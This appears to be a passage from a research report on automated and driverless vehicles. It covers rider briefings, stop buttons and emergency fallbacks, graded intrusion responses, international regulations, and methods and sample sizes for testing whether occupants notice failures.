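Wang (2026) reports that, after several fatal crashes, China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 requiring carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators recommends teaching drivers what a system can and cannot do, how to switch it on and off, and the risks of relying on it too much. These lessons would help with ordinary faults as well as attacks. They also address the problem Li and colleagues describe, that drivers often overestimate automated systems and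 do not know their weaknesses.

A supervising driver should practise spotting a silent failure and correcting it. A fallback-ready user needs to practise taking over, including looking at the road before steering. Both should learn that they do not have to work out whether an attack or a fault is to blame before acting. Even a good programme will miss people who borrow the car or buy it second-hand, so carmakers cannot assume that everyone in the driver's seat has completed it.

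### A briefing for first-time riders

Robotaxi riders will not sit through ten minutes of slides before a ride that may be just as short. They may accept a short message at the start, but the person who booked may be the only one who sees it in the app, so the car should also play it aloud once everyone is seated.

Riders need some preparation, because sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes have happened on real trips, as Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*. But asking them to look out for cyberattacks would make them anxious without giving them anything useful to do. No published experiment appears to have tested a briefing on robotaxi riders, so the wording below is a judgement based on evidence from drivers.

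> Fasten your seat belt. Check the address on the screen. Short stops and detours are normal. If the car stops unexpectedly, stay inside unless you see smoke or fire, or the voice above the door says to leave. If anything worries you, press Help or phone us. Never pay or type a password on the screen.

The message has 56 words and takes about 22 seconds to say. Each line has a specific purpose:

| Line | Why it is there |
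|---|---|
| Fasten your seat belt. | It protects riders in a sudden stop or a crash, even if they never notice a fault. They also have to do it before anything goes wrong. |
| Check the address on the screen. | The car cannot tell that a valid address is the wrong one, but the rider can. At the start of the trip, even somebody who does not know the city can compare it with where they meant to go. |
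| Short stops and detours are normal. | This should reduce false alarms. The word "short" matters, because riders should not sit patiently through a stop that never ends. |
| If the car stops unexpectedly, stay inside unless you see smoke or fire, or the voice above the door says to leave. | It tells riders what to do without asking them to diagnose the cause. The exceptions cover a fire and a stop in a place where staying would be more dangerous. |
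| If anything worries you, press Help or phone us. | Riders can report a doubt without being sure that something is wrong. The phone gives them another way to get through if the button fails, as it did for some passengers in Wuhan. |
| Never pay or type a password on the screen. | It prepares riders for a ransom message like the one that Alam and colleagues staged, without mentioning hackers. |

The car has to behave as the briefing describes. If the operator normally takes payments on the rear screen, the briefing's last line will confuse people, and the operator should move payments to the app. If the car has no separate, protected speaker above the door, the line about the voice needs different wording.

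Regular riders will soon stop listening to the full message. For people riding alone, the operator could shorten it to the seat belt and the address after a few trips, and bring back the rest after a long break or a change in how the car works. When several people are riding, the operator should play the full message, because the account holder's experience does not prepare the others.

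## Providing useful actions and a fallback that does not need the occupant

A briefing that tells riders to press Help or stay inside is useful only if the button works and the car has stopped somewhere reasonable. If there is a problem, passengers in a driverless car can ask it to stop, call the staff, or get out once it is stationary. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, already requires that passengers have a way to request a stop and a way to get out. If the vehicle's safety design relies on remote staff, it also requires an audiovisual link to them. The designer still has to make these functions work when the network is down or an intruder has got into the software.

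| Action | What it needs | If the network is down | If an intruder may control the driving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the car to stop | A button in the cabin and a computer that can find a place to stop | Works, unless the request goes through the operator's servers | May fail, unless a separate controller can brake the car |
| Call the staff | Power, a signal and somebody free to answer | Fails, unless the car can use another network | Works if the voice line is separate from the driving computer |
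| Get out | A stationary car and a door that opens | Works | Works if the door has a mechanical release |

### What a stop button should do

Pressing a stop button could make the car pull over at the next safe place, or brake at once in its lane. Pulling over is better for nearly every reason a passenger might want to stop, such as nausea, a wrong address or a strange noise. The European rules take this approach by letting the passenger request a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and to stop in the safest possible place. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs 24 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, and 117 metres and 7.6 seconds from 110 km/h. The button is therefore no use when the car has failed to detect a pedestrian, but it can help with a wrong route or a slow drift.

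Whether a stop button should make the car brake at once or pull over depends on how often the people who press it are in real danger. Suppose that riding on in a failing car is 50 times as dangerous as being stopped in a live traffic lane. Braking at once is then worthwhile only if more than one press in 50 is made during such a failure. If stopping in a side street is a hundred times safer than stopping in the lane, pulling over is worthwhile even if only one press in 5,000 is made during a failure, ignoring the extra seconds it takes.

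Pulling over relies on the sensors and software that may be at fault. A separate controller can stop the car if it has not started to pull over within a few seconds of the occupant pressing the button. The controller needs enough sensing to keep the car in its lane, because a car that brakes on a bend without sensing the lane may leave the road. The car will often stop in live traffic, so this fallback should be the last resort.

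Some presses of the stop button will be accidents or pranks. If one trip in 2,000 ends with a needless press, an operator with 100,000 trips a day will have 50 needless stops a day. Such stops are tolerable on side streets but not on a motorway. A cancel option helps, and it also protects a passenger whose car is stopping beside somebody threatening. A stiff or covered button would also reduce accidental presses, but it would exclude people with weak hands or poor sight.

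The operator also needs a way to stop cars remotely, but if one command can stop every car, an intruder or a bad software update could halt the whole fleet. Requiring a second member of staff to approve any command that stops many cars would reduce that risk. The operator should also record when passengers press the stop button. The European list of events that a vehicle must record includes requests to and from remote staff and every minimal risk manoeuvre, but has no separate entry for a passenger's stop request.

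### Calling the staff and leaving the car

A call can fail because too many people are calling, as may have happened with the SOS lines in Wuhan. If 100 cars stop together, each call takes five minutes, and ten agents are on duty, the last caller waits 45 minutes. Twenty agents would cut this to 20 minutes, which is still a long time on an elevated road. A recorded message can reach every connected car in the first minute, and the agents can then start with passengers who are in live lanes or have reported smoke or illness. The cameras that European rules require for remote staff would help the agents decide whom to help first.

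A second mobile carrier keeps the car connected if the first one fails, though a widespread power cut may disable both. A passenger's own phone can make an emergency call over any network it can reach. If no call can connect, the car should tell the passenger immediately instead of playing a ringing tone.

The operator also needs a second way to reach the passenger. If a car stops communicating, the operator's staff can text the passenger, but the number on the booking may belong to a parent or an employer who is not in the car. The app should therefore ask for the passenger's own number when somebody books for another person. Passengers without a phone or a signal still need the protected speaker above the door.

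European rules require that, in an emergency, automatic doors unlock when it is safe and passengers can get out once the vehicle has stopped. Remote staff must also be able to open power-operated doors. A dead or compromised computer might never unlock the doors, so each door needs a mechanical release that people can find by touch and use without power. A car can warn of approaching traffic and unlock the kerb-side doors first, but it should not block the mechanical release once it has stopped, because a passenger may have smelt smoke that no sensor has detected.

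Staff can sometimes save passengers from walking through traffic. After a car has completed a minimal risk manoeuvre, the European rules let staff ask it to drive itself to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, if it can still do so safely. At 6 km/h it covers 100 metres in one minute, and staying in the car may well be safer than crossing two lanes on foot.

### What the vehicle has to do unaided

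A sleeping passenger will not use any of these controls, so the vehicle has to detect and respond to the problem without help from anyone inside. Under the European rules, the driving system must diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still do the whole driving task. It continues if the fault is minor, and performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if a failure prevents it from driving. It must signal major failures to the passengers immediately and tell them that it intends to stop. After stopping, it may drive on only when its self-checks or the staff confirm that the cause has gone.

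Between normal driving and a stop, the vehicle can give up functions in stages. One reasonable sequence, which each designer would have to adapt, is this:

| What has happened | What the vehicle gives up | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The link to the staff has dropped | New trips, and roads where it often needs advice | The current trip, if it can finish without help |
| One of several sensors has failed | High speeds, and conditions in which it needs that sensor | Slower driving on an easier route |
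| There is weak evidence of an intrusion | Remote commands and software updates | Driving on board, and a separate voice line |
| It can no longer do the whole driving task | The trip | Enough steering and braking to pull over |
| The main driving computer has failed | The choice of a good stopping place | Backup braking in its lane, hazard lights and the protected speaker |

Responding in stages is especially useful against intrusions, because the first evidence is usually weak and most alarms are false. If the alarm is false, refusing remote commands for ten minutes does little harm, but disconnecting the car completely does more because it also cuts off the passenger's call for help. A bad update could set off the detector in every car at once, and if an operator's cars all respond by stopping in their lanes, they could cause a disruption like the Wuhan outage.

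### A proposal for graded responses to intrusion

A more finely graded response appears in a proposal by Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their system, RAIL, watches for three signs of trouble: the car turns more or less than it planned to, a collision is getting close, or the lidar readings look abnormal. Each sign gets a risk value *r* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*, and the system combines them into one score:

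risk score = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*r*₁)(1 − *w*₂*r*₂)(1 − *w*₃*r*₃)

The weights are 0.3 for steering, 0.4 for a close collision and 0.3 for the lidar. If the three risks are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.76 × 0.92 × 0.97, or about 0.32. The system intervenes above 0.3. It chooses a safeguard, such as a limit on steering, extra braking or a speed cap, and mixes it with the driving software's own command:

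final command = (1 − *α*) × software's command + *α* × safeguard

The safeguard's share of control, *α*, grows with the risk. If the software commands 0.5 of the full steering angle, the safeguard commands 0.1, and *α* is 0.25, the car steers at 0.4 of the full angle. A human can override the result at any time.

With the weights Wasif and colleagues use, a maximum steering or lidar risk gives a score of exactly 0.3 if the other two risks are zero. The score must exceed 0.3 before the system acts, so at least one other risk must be above zero, although they write that one strong sign is enough to raise the score.

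The team tested RAIL in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, under two kinds of interference. In one, the car pulled to the side, surged or slowed for five seconds in every thirty. In the other, it reacted to an obstacle that was not there. The table compares RAIL with HAIM-DRL, an earlier system that also learns from human corrections.

| Result under attack | Steering or speed interference: RAIL / HAIM-DRL | Phantom obstacle: RAIL / HAIM-DRL |
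|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a crash or leaving the road | 68% / 62% | 80% / 77% |
| A human took over | 37% / 74% | 3% / 17% |
| The attack led to a crash or the car leaving the road | 34% / 65% | 11% / 20% |

Halving the takeovers is a large improvement, but the reported figures are inconsistent. Under the first kind of interference, HAIM-DRL's rates of reaching the goal without a crash and of ending in a crash add up to 127%, though no run can do both. Either the percentages cover different sets of runs or the team did not count outcomes as it defined them, so the size of RAIL's advantage is uncertain. The team also tested RAIL without attacks in a second simulator, CARLA, where it reached its goal in only 41% of runs. That was more often than the three systems it was compared with, but RAIL had slightly more safety violations than two of them.

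None of these tests involved passengers. RAIL relies on a human who can take the controls, so a robotaxi using it would need another fallback for situations like those in the 37% of runs where a human took over. The paper leaves a fuller study of human factors for later.

Blending could also hide the problem from passengers. If the safeguard halves a sideways drift, somebody who responds to the accumulated error, as the drivers in the Leeds steering experiment seemed to do, will take about 40% longer to notice it. The reduction in danger is worth the delay, but a car that keeps correcting itself for more than a few seconds should report this to the operator, and pull over if the cause remains.

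### Whether to count the occupant as a safeguard

Some designers treat occupants as a last layer of defence. RAIL keeps the human override, and Almani and colleagues wanted users to check suspicious traffic warnings. The best reason to do so is that people do not share the software's faults. A passenger may be the only one who knows that the address is wrong, smells burning plastic or sees that a fellow passenger is ill. Even an unreliable safeguard may be worth keeping if it could save lives and has few drawbacks.

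Opponents reply that the passenger may be a child, blind, drunk or asleep, and cannot steer in any case. A maker that counts on passengers has less reason to improve the vehicle's own fault detection, and after a crash it can blame them for not pressing a button. It can also greatly underestimate injuries. Suppose the failures a vehicle misses would injure somebody on ten trips in a million. A designer who assumes passengers catch half of these failures will predict injuries on five trips. If passengers actually catch 5%, the true number is 9.5, nearly twice the prediction.

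For driverless vehicles, the better policy is to give passengers the controls but assume in the safety calculation that nobody will use them. Under this policy, however, a maker that gets no credit for a stop button, and has to deal with every needless press, may prefer to leave it out. A legal requirement for the button solves that problem. At Levels 2 and 3, the maker has to count on the person in the driver's seat, so it must check that this person can respond.

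### Current rules for people who may have to drive

At Level 2, the relevant international rule is the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver control assistance systems and came into force on 22 September 2024. The driver remains responsible, and the system must check that the driver is paying attention and escalate its warnings if not. The European Union applies the regulation's technical requirements on a voluntary basis to cars that have such a system.

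UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 automated lane keeping. The car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, and performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. Except in a severe failure, the car must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it starts the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in that time.

China published its mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. If a Level 3 user fails to take over, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so.

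The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility according to whether anyone on board can take over. A "user-in-charge" is immune from most driving offences while the car drives itself, but must respond to a transition demand. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

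### Current rules for passengers and for cybersecurity

The European rules on stop requests, calls and doors have so far applied to few vehicles, because a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting that limit, starting with automated valet parking, and leaves the passenger provisions unchanged.

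A wider UN regulation on automated driving systems, draft Regulation 185, is close to adoption but still a draft in early December 2026. It requires the systems to drive at least as well as a competent human, and it requires audited safety management and continuous monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the draft fails if more than a fifth of them do. The earliest likely date for adoption is therefore the end of January 2027. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put entry into force about a month away, which was too early for the regulation itself.

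The UN forum also adopted a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on 24 June. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its safety standards in the coming years.

Governments are already proposing changes to both texts. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises the papers for an October meeting in Sydney, several of which deal with problems described above:

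- Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group want handover signals that use more than one sense, and want the car to switch off its own films and games when a handover starts. If the user is not properly engaged in time, the car would keep control and move to a safe stop. To count as engaged, the user would have to be in a physical position to operate the driving controls and have responded appropriately to the handover, but could look at any of several areas relevant to driving instead of just one.
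- The UK wants to consider what a car should do when it expects remote support and does not get it. It also lists open questions about the stopped state and what must follow it.
- The European Commission proposes an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

The stopped state is still loosely defined. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but the regulation does not specify how it gets there. An operator could meet that description even if the car stops in an awkward place and gives its passengers very little information.

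US federal safety standards deal mainly with the vehicle's equipment. In 2022 NHTSA adapted its crash protection standards to vehicles without manual controls. The changes cover seats, belts and airbags, but not what passengers should be told about a fault. A vehicle that cannot meet a remaining standard written for a human driver needs an exemption. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on human-machine interfaces, remote assistance and driverless deployment. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

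Cybersecurity rules mostly concern the manufacturer. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run an approved cybersecurity management system and to monitor, detect and respond to attacks on their vehicles. The 2021 engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to manage cyber risks from a vehicle's design to its retirement. Neither specifies what to tell passengers during an intrusion. The duty to signal major failures under the European regulation partly addresses this, but that regulation defines a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. An intruder who only copies journey data causes no such failure, so any duty to tell passengers has to come from other law, such as data protection.

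### What to tell people afterwards

The operator's response continues after everyone is out of the car. In the first experiment by Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, the company's response affected trust in the company even more than trust in the car. Trust in the company averaged about 48 out of 100 after a good response and 18 after a bad one.

The team then repeated the experiment with 155 people in the UK and 155 in Japan, matched for age, gender and attitudes to automated vehicles. Everyone first read a review that rated the car's cybersecurity as low, medium or high, and learned how the company responded after the attack. As before, the good response included prompt notice to customers and compensation, and the bad one included neither.

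| Average score out of 100 | UK: good / bad response | Japan: good / bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car | 38 / 26 | 44 / 28 |
| Trust in the company | 38 / 20 | 48 / 27 |
| Agreement that the company was most to blame | 57 / 71 | 49 / 58 |

A good response helped in both countries, but it did not restore trust in the car to its starting level of 76 in the UK and 66 in Japan. The countries differed mainly in how preparation affected trust. When the car had a low security rating, trust in the company ended at 17 in the UK and 37 in Japan. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues suggest a cultural explanation, such as greater tolerance of a company's failings in Japan, but the experiment did not test it. The participants came from online panels.

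The paper also infers that how much people blame a company depends mainly on how appropriate they find its response. That is plausible, but the analysis can hardly separate the effect of perceived appropriateness from the effect of the response itself. People rated the good response 64 for appropriateness and the bad one 21, so their ratings mostly reflect which version they had read.

The evidence is less clear on whether one company's bad response harms the others. In the UK and Japan experiment, people who read the bad response were less willing to use any automated vehicle. Their trust in other vehicles was also lower, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that people limit their distrust to the car involved, but a result so close to the threshold is poor evidence that trust in other vehicles was unaffected.

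Trust may stay low even after the car works properly again. According to a summary by Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Lim and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after a cyberattack and recovered only partly once the system returned to driving without errors. Passengers' caution is reasonable, because one smooth ride is almost no evidence of a repair. If an unrepaired fault appears on one ride in 100, the other 99 will still go smoothly.

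After the ride, the company should tell passengers what failed, whether the failure affected the driving, whether anyone obtained personal data, what the company has changed, and what passengers should do, such as change a password. If the company does not yet know the cause, it can say so and give a date for the next update. It should send this information to everyone who was in an affected car, including those who noticed nothing, because they may have lost the same data and have no other way to find out.

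## Testing whether occupants become aware

A car could meet the current rules even if its passengers never notice or understand its alerts. De Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who is driving?* that type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle model before sale, does not yet seriously consider how well the driver and the system interact. A designer who wants to know whether passengers will notice a fault has to test it, and such a test can easily make passengers seem more aware than they are.

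### A procedure for a new display or alert

Suppose a designer changes the screen to show the address the passenger entered next to the car's current destination. The test should show whether passengers notice when the two stop matching.

The participants should have no technical training, and some should be old, have poor sight or hearing, or have never driven. People with weaker skills may give different results from average drivers, as Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021) warn in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, which examines how an authority might run such tests. The invitation can describe a study of comfort in driverless cars, without mentioning faults or security. An ethics committee has to approve this, and the researchers have to explain the real purpose afterwards.

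Participants enter a destination in a part of town they don't know, sit in the back, and use their phones, wear headphones, chat or doze as they would on any ride. No researcher sits beside them, because people may look to a researcher for cues or try to please one. After about 20 uneventful minutes, the car turns towards another address without announcement. The ride continues long enough for even slow participants to react. A staff member watches by camera and can end the ride, because a participant who believes the failure is real may try to get out or call the police.

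The researchers randomly assign people to four groups. One group experiences the failure with the new display, and another experiences it with the old display. A third has no failure, and a fourth takes a harmless detour around roadworks while the address stays the same. Everyone answers the same questions. If 70% of passengers report a problem when the address changes and 10% report one during the detour, the new display helps them distinguish the failure from a harmless detour. If the figures are 70% and 65%, passengers are mostly reacting to the unexpected turn.

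The staff who run these tests need a fixed script. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues let four experimenters decide when to issue takeover requests in a simulated Level 3 car. One often issued a gentle request. The other three more often let the situation get worse, so their participants frequently took over before any request came.

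It also helps to test the measure on a deliberately bad display. Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2025) did this in a driving simulator to see whether a questionnaire could distinguish poor, intermediate and good designs. If all three designs score the same, researchers will not learn much about a new design from that measure.

### Why only the first failure is a surprise

After one staged failure, participants know what the study is about. Psychologists who study inattentional blindness, in which people busy with a task miss something in plain view, therefore use only one surprise per person. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) needed about 25,000 online participants for five experiments because each person could contribute only one useful trial. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross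 was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared, and 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual.

If 30 people in a vehicle study each experience six failures, the study produces 180 responses, but only 30 are to a first, unexpected failure. The other 150 show how people perform once they know the car can fail, which may be useful for training but is weak evidence of how they would respond on an ordinary ride. Practice also speeds people up; Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road studies in which people responded faster to takeover requests over several rides.

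A practice session, or hearing from an earlier participant, can lead people to expect a problem before the test begins. At the end, the researchers should ask participants whether they had expected something to go wrong, and report the results with and without those who had.

### Asking without giving the answer away

People can notice far more when they know what to look for. In *Understanding cyclists’ perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024), 37 people cycled past a car whose driver sometimes wore a costume that looked like an empty seat. After four passes, two with the driver hidden, 30% of the cyclists mentioned the missing driver unprompted. The researchers then told them that the car could drive itself and asked them to call out whether they saw a driver. They were correct 93% of the time.

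The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts people and the second counts answers, and the cyclists had passed the car several times by the second measurement. Some of the other 70% may have seen the empty seat without thinking it worth mentioning. But the instruction clearly made people look at the car more often and for longer. A designer who asks participants to "watch for anything odd" is therefore measuring what people notice when told to look, but passengers get no such instruction.

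Questions after the ride can reveal the failure too. They should run from open to specific, with no way to go back and change an answer:

1. How was your ride?
2. Did anything happen that you didn't expect?
3. Did anything seem to be wrong with the car?
4. If so, what do you think it was?
5. Some cars drove towards a different address. Did yours?

Only the first two answers can count as spontaneous reports. The third question suggests a fault and the fifth reveals it, so someone who first mentions the address in answer to the fifth has at best recognised it.

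Even careful questions produce errors in both directions. In one of the experiments by Nartker and colleagues, 7.2% of people who had seen no extra object said they had noticed something unusual, so a test needs failure-free rides. People also deny noticing things they partly saw. Of those who said they had not noticed the red line, 63.6% then picked the correct side of the screen, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This would be expected if about 27% knew the side and the rest guessed.

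A similar follow-up for passengers would show them two addresses and ask which one the car was heading for. The answer may explain why a display failed, but it should not count as evidence that the display worked, because a passenger who can pick out the address only when a researcher asks did not benefit from the display during the ride.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
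|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous report | Something seemed odd enough to mention | People who noticed but took it for normal, or felt foolish about speaking up |
| Time to notice | Whether there was still time to act | The moment of noticing itself, which comes before any remark or button press |
| Correct diagnosis | Whether the person knows what failed | People who respond well without knowing the cause; lucky guesses also count |
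| Useful action | Whether noticing did any good | People who noticed and decided to wait |
| Gaze | Whether the person looked at the cue | Whether they took it in, and anything they heard or felt |
| Frozen-simulation questions | What the person knows at that moment | How they would have behaved next without the interruption |
| Takeover lead time | How much time a driver had left | Whether the driver understood, and everybody without controls |
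| Trust scales | How people feel about the car | Whether they noticed anything |

An average time to notice is misleading if some people never notice. If 30 passengers press Help after an average of 20 seconds and another 20 never press it, the average covers only the 30 who pressed it. A better measure is the share of all 50 who had responded within 10, 30 and 60 seconds.

The standard method for asking questions while a simulation is frozen is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher stops the simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens, and asks about the situation, for example where the car is heading. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's record. Participants learn from the questions what the researcher is interested in, so in a test of surprise the researcher should ask them only once, at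 the end.

Takeover lead time is the time a driver has left to prevent a crash when they take over, such as the time before the vehicle reached the road edge in the Leeds steering experiment. For a passenger, the nearest equivalent is the time left in which a call or a stop request could still help.

Behaviour alone is weak evidence of what a person knows. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, give the example of a driver who sends a text message in a car that needs supervision. The driver may believe the car is doing all the driving, or may know it needs supervision and text anyway. A confused person can also do the right thing by luck or because the display prompts them to. Plum and Shi know of no standard way to measure awareness of the driving mode, and they recommend combining several measures.

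Researchers should decide before the test which combination of measures counts as noticing. If they choose from the eight measures afterwards, they will nearly always find one that makes the display seem effective.

### How many people a test needs

If a share *p* of all riders would notice the failure, the chance that everyone in a random sample of *n* people notices is *p*ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% notice, that chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is 0.9. With 28 people it is 5.2%, and with 29 it is 4.7%. The test therefore needs 29 people, and all of them must notice. In general, when nobody misses the failure,

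*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*p*)

rounded up, which gives 299 people for a claim of 99%. A larger test can allow a few misses:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | No misses | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% notice | 29 people | 46 | 61 |
| At least 99% notice | 299 people | 473 | 628 |

The smallest test, in which all 29 people must notice the alert, often fails good designs. An alert that 95% of riders would notice has only a 23% chance of passing, and one that 99% would notice still fails a quarter of the time. With 46 people and one miss allowed, the 99% alert passes 92% of the time. Researchers have to choose the sample size beforehand. If they keep adding people after a miss until the alert passes, the result no longer has 95% confidence.

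A perfect score in a small test also doesn't show that every passenger would notice a failure. If all 50 people in a test notice it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), because at that rate all 50 would notice about 5% of the time: (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Over 1,000 real failures, about 58 passengers would not notice. Dividing three by the number of people tested gives a quick approximation of the upper limit.

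All of this assumes that the sample resembles the riders. If 5% of riders cannot read the screen, a random sample of 29 has a 23% chance of including none of them. Such groups need separate tests, or at least separately reported results.

Comparing two displays takes more people than many studies have used. Researchers need about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% in the share of occupants who notice a problem, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 30% to 40%, they need about 356 in each group.

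Tests of average scores have the same problem. Westerhuis and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 156 to 397 measurements, depending on how much risk of a wrong conclusion the authority accepts. Halving the difference roughly quadruples these numbers. Westerhuis and colleagues also stress that there is no agreement on what counts as safe enough. A study of thousands of drivers gave lawmakers a basis for setting alcohol limits, but no comparable evidence exists for deciding how many passengers should notice a fault.

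### Films, simulators, hidden drivers and real fleets

Filmed rides are the cheapest way to reach hundreds of people, and they work well for testing wording, such as whether people understand "The car is pulling over". They are a poor test of what occupants would notice, because the viewer is already facing the screen, has little else to do, and feels no movement.

In a simulator, researchers can expose every participant to the same failure, even a dangerous one, and pause to ask questions. Evidence is mixed on how well the results transfer to real roads. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road research in which people responded to takeover requests faster than in simulators, so simulator studies may overestimate how long people take to respond. But people could hear or see those requests, so the finding does not show that they notice silent failures more often on the road.

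Simulator motion is a further difficulty when testing faults that passengers should feel. In *Effect of motion mismatches on ratings of motion incongruence and simulator sickness*, 52 people rode passively through a recorded city drive twelve times while the researchers made some of the motion too weak, too strong, missing or false. They rated how wrong the motion was and how sick they felt. A test of jerky braking needs similar ratings from rides without the failure, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether passengers are reacting to the braking or to a flaw in the simulator.

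A car with a hidden human driver lets researchers test people on real roads with real movement. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put the participant in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a partition and a screen that showed the road ahead live. Without the dummy steering wheel and pedals they added, this would be close to a robotaxi cabin. Their results do not carry over to ordinary passengers, because the eight participants were professional driving assessors who had to describe their thoughts aloud, and both their expertise and the talking probably kept them attentive. The method is also prone to technical problems, which made the team lose two further participants and cut another drive short after 11 minutes. On public roads, researchers can stage only faults that leave the driving safe, such as a frozen screen or a changed address, so braking faults need a test track.

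Fleets in service have real failures with passengers on board, but researchers cannot produce them on demand. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) asked riders about close calls. The questions covered the location, speed and weather, whether the car gave any warning, how the rider reacted, and whether they pressed a button. Only riders who noticed a close call can answer these questions.

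An operator can avoid this by starting from its own records. It can ask the open questions of every passenger whose ride had a logged fault, including those who never complained. If one ride in 1,000 has a suitable fault, an operator with 100,000 rides a day could reach 299 passengers in three days. If only a third answer, getting 299 replies would take nine days. Passengers who noticed the fault may also be more likely to reply. The method also misses faults that the vehicle failed to log, which are the ones where an attentive passenger would be most useful.

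### The TNO tests and the European code of practice

Two existing methods cover part of this work, both mainly for people in the driver's seat. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO developed a way to look for mode confusion, described in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*. SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken.

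They start with the owner's manual and draw a diagram of the car's modes and the changes between them. For each message between car and driver, they then ask whether it is sent, whether the recipient perceives it, and whether the recipient understands it. They check for each possible failure on the road.

The team tried this near Düsseldorf in a BMW 740d, which can be driven at any level from manual to Level 3, the latter in slow motorway traffic. The manual suggested that a hands-free Level 2 mode would start by itself, but it did so only when the driver let go of the wheel. On another drive, the traffic ahead sped up and the Level 3 mode prompted the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator while barely touching the wheel, and nothing happened, because under the UN rules for such systems the pedal works only if the driver is also holding the wheel. On a third occasion, the display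 showed that the mode was "ending soon", with no countdown.

These few drives produced useful discoveries, but they show only that a confusing moment can occur, not how many drivers it would confuse. The testers also knew what they were looking for. The accelerator problem appeared only because the traffic happened to speed up at the right time, and van der Ploeg and colleagues say that how to find all such conditions remains an open question. As they describe it, de Goede and colleagues at the Dutch road safety institute SWOV instead built mock-ups of confusing displays in a virtual-reality simulator and froze the ride to ask participants about the active mode. A designer could use road drives to find problems and the simulator to count how many people have them.

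The three stages also apply to passenger alerts. If a car announces that it has lost its link, a passenger with headphones may not hear it, and one who hears it may not realise that the Help button will no longer connect.

The European code comes from L3Pilot, an EU-funded project that ran from 2017 to 2021. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) sets out 155 main questions for developers of Level 3 and 4 cars. Several concern controllability, meaning whether people can keep a failure from becoming dangerous. During design, experts try a prototype and look at failures as well as normal handovers. Before sale, the developer may hold a customer clinic, where ordinary users try the car. Questions at this stage include whether drivers perceive the car's information quickly enough to react, and whether they can control the car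 after it loses some functions. After launch, the developer looks for misuse and declining skills.

The code ensures that somebody has considered these points, but "no" can be an acceptable answer, and the questions on controllability set no pass mark. They also allow developers to approve a design on expert assessment alone, which is little evidence of how untrained people would cope. The code developed from an older European one for driver assistance, which does set a pass mark. For the class in which at least 90% of drivers should cope, the older code accepts a design if all 20 ordinary drivers in a test succeed, although that result establishes only that at least about 86% would.

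Cao and colleagues expect much of their code to apply to robotaxis too, but it mainly covers cars with a steering wheel and an available driver. A developer testing passengers would have to replace "Can the driver take over?" with questions such as "Do passengers know that the car has stopped because of a fault?" and "Do they stay inside when they should?"

### A checklist for claims that occupants will notice

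- **Who took part?** Employees, engineers and students are poor substitutes for the public.
- **What were they doing?** People who sat in front and watched the road do not represent a passenger with a phone in the back.
- **What did they expect?** Look at the invitation, the consent form and any practice session.
- **Was it their first failure?** Set aside results that mix first and later ones.
- **What counted as noticing?** A takeover, a glance or a lower trust score is not enough by itself, and the definition should date from before the test.
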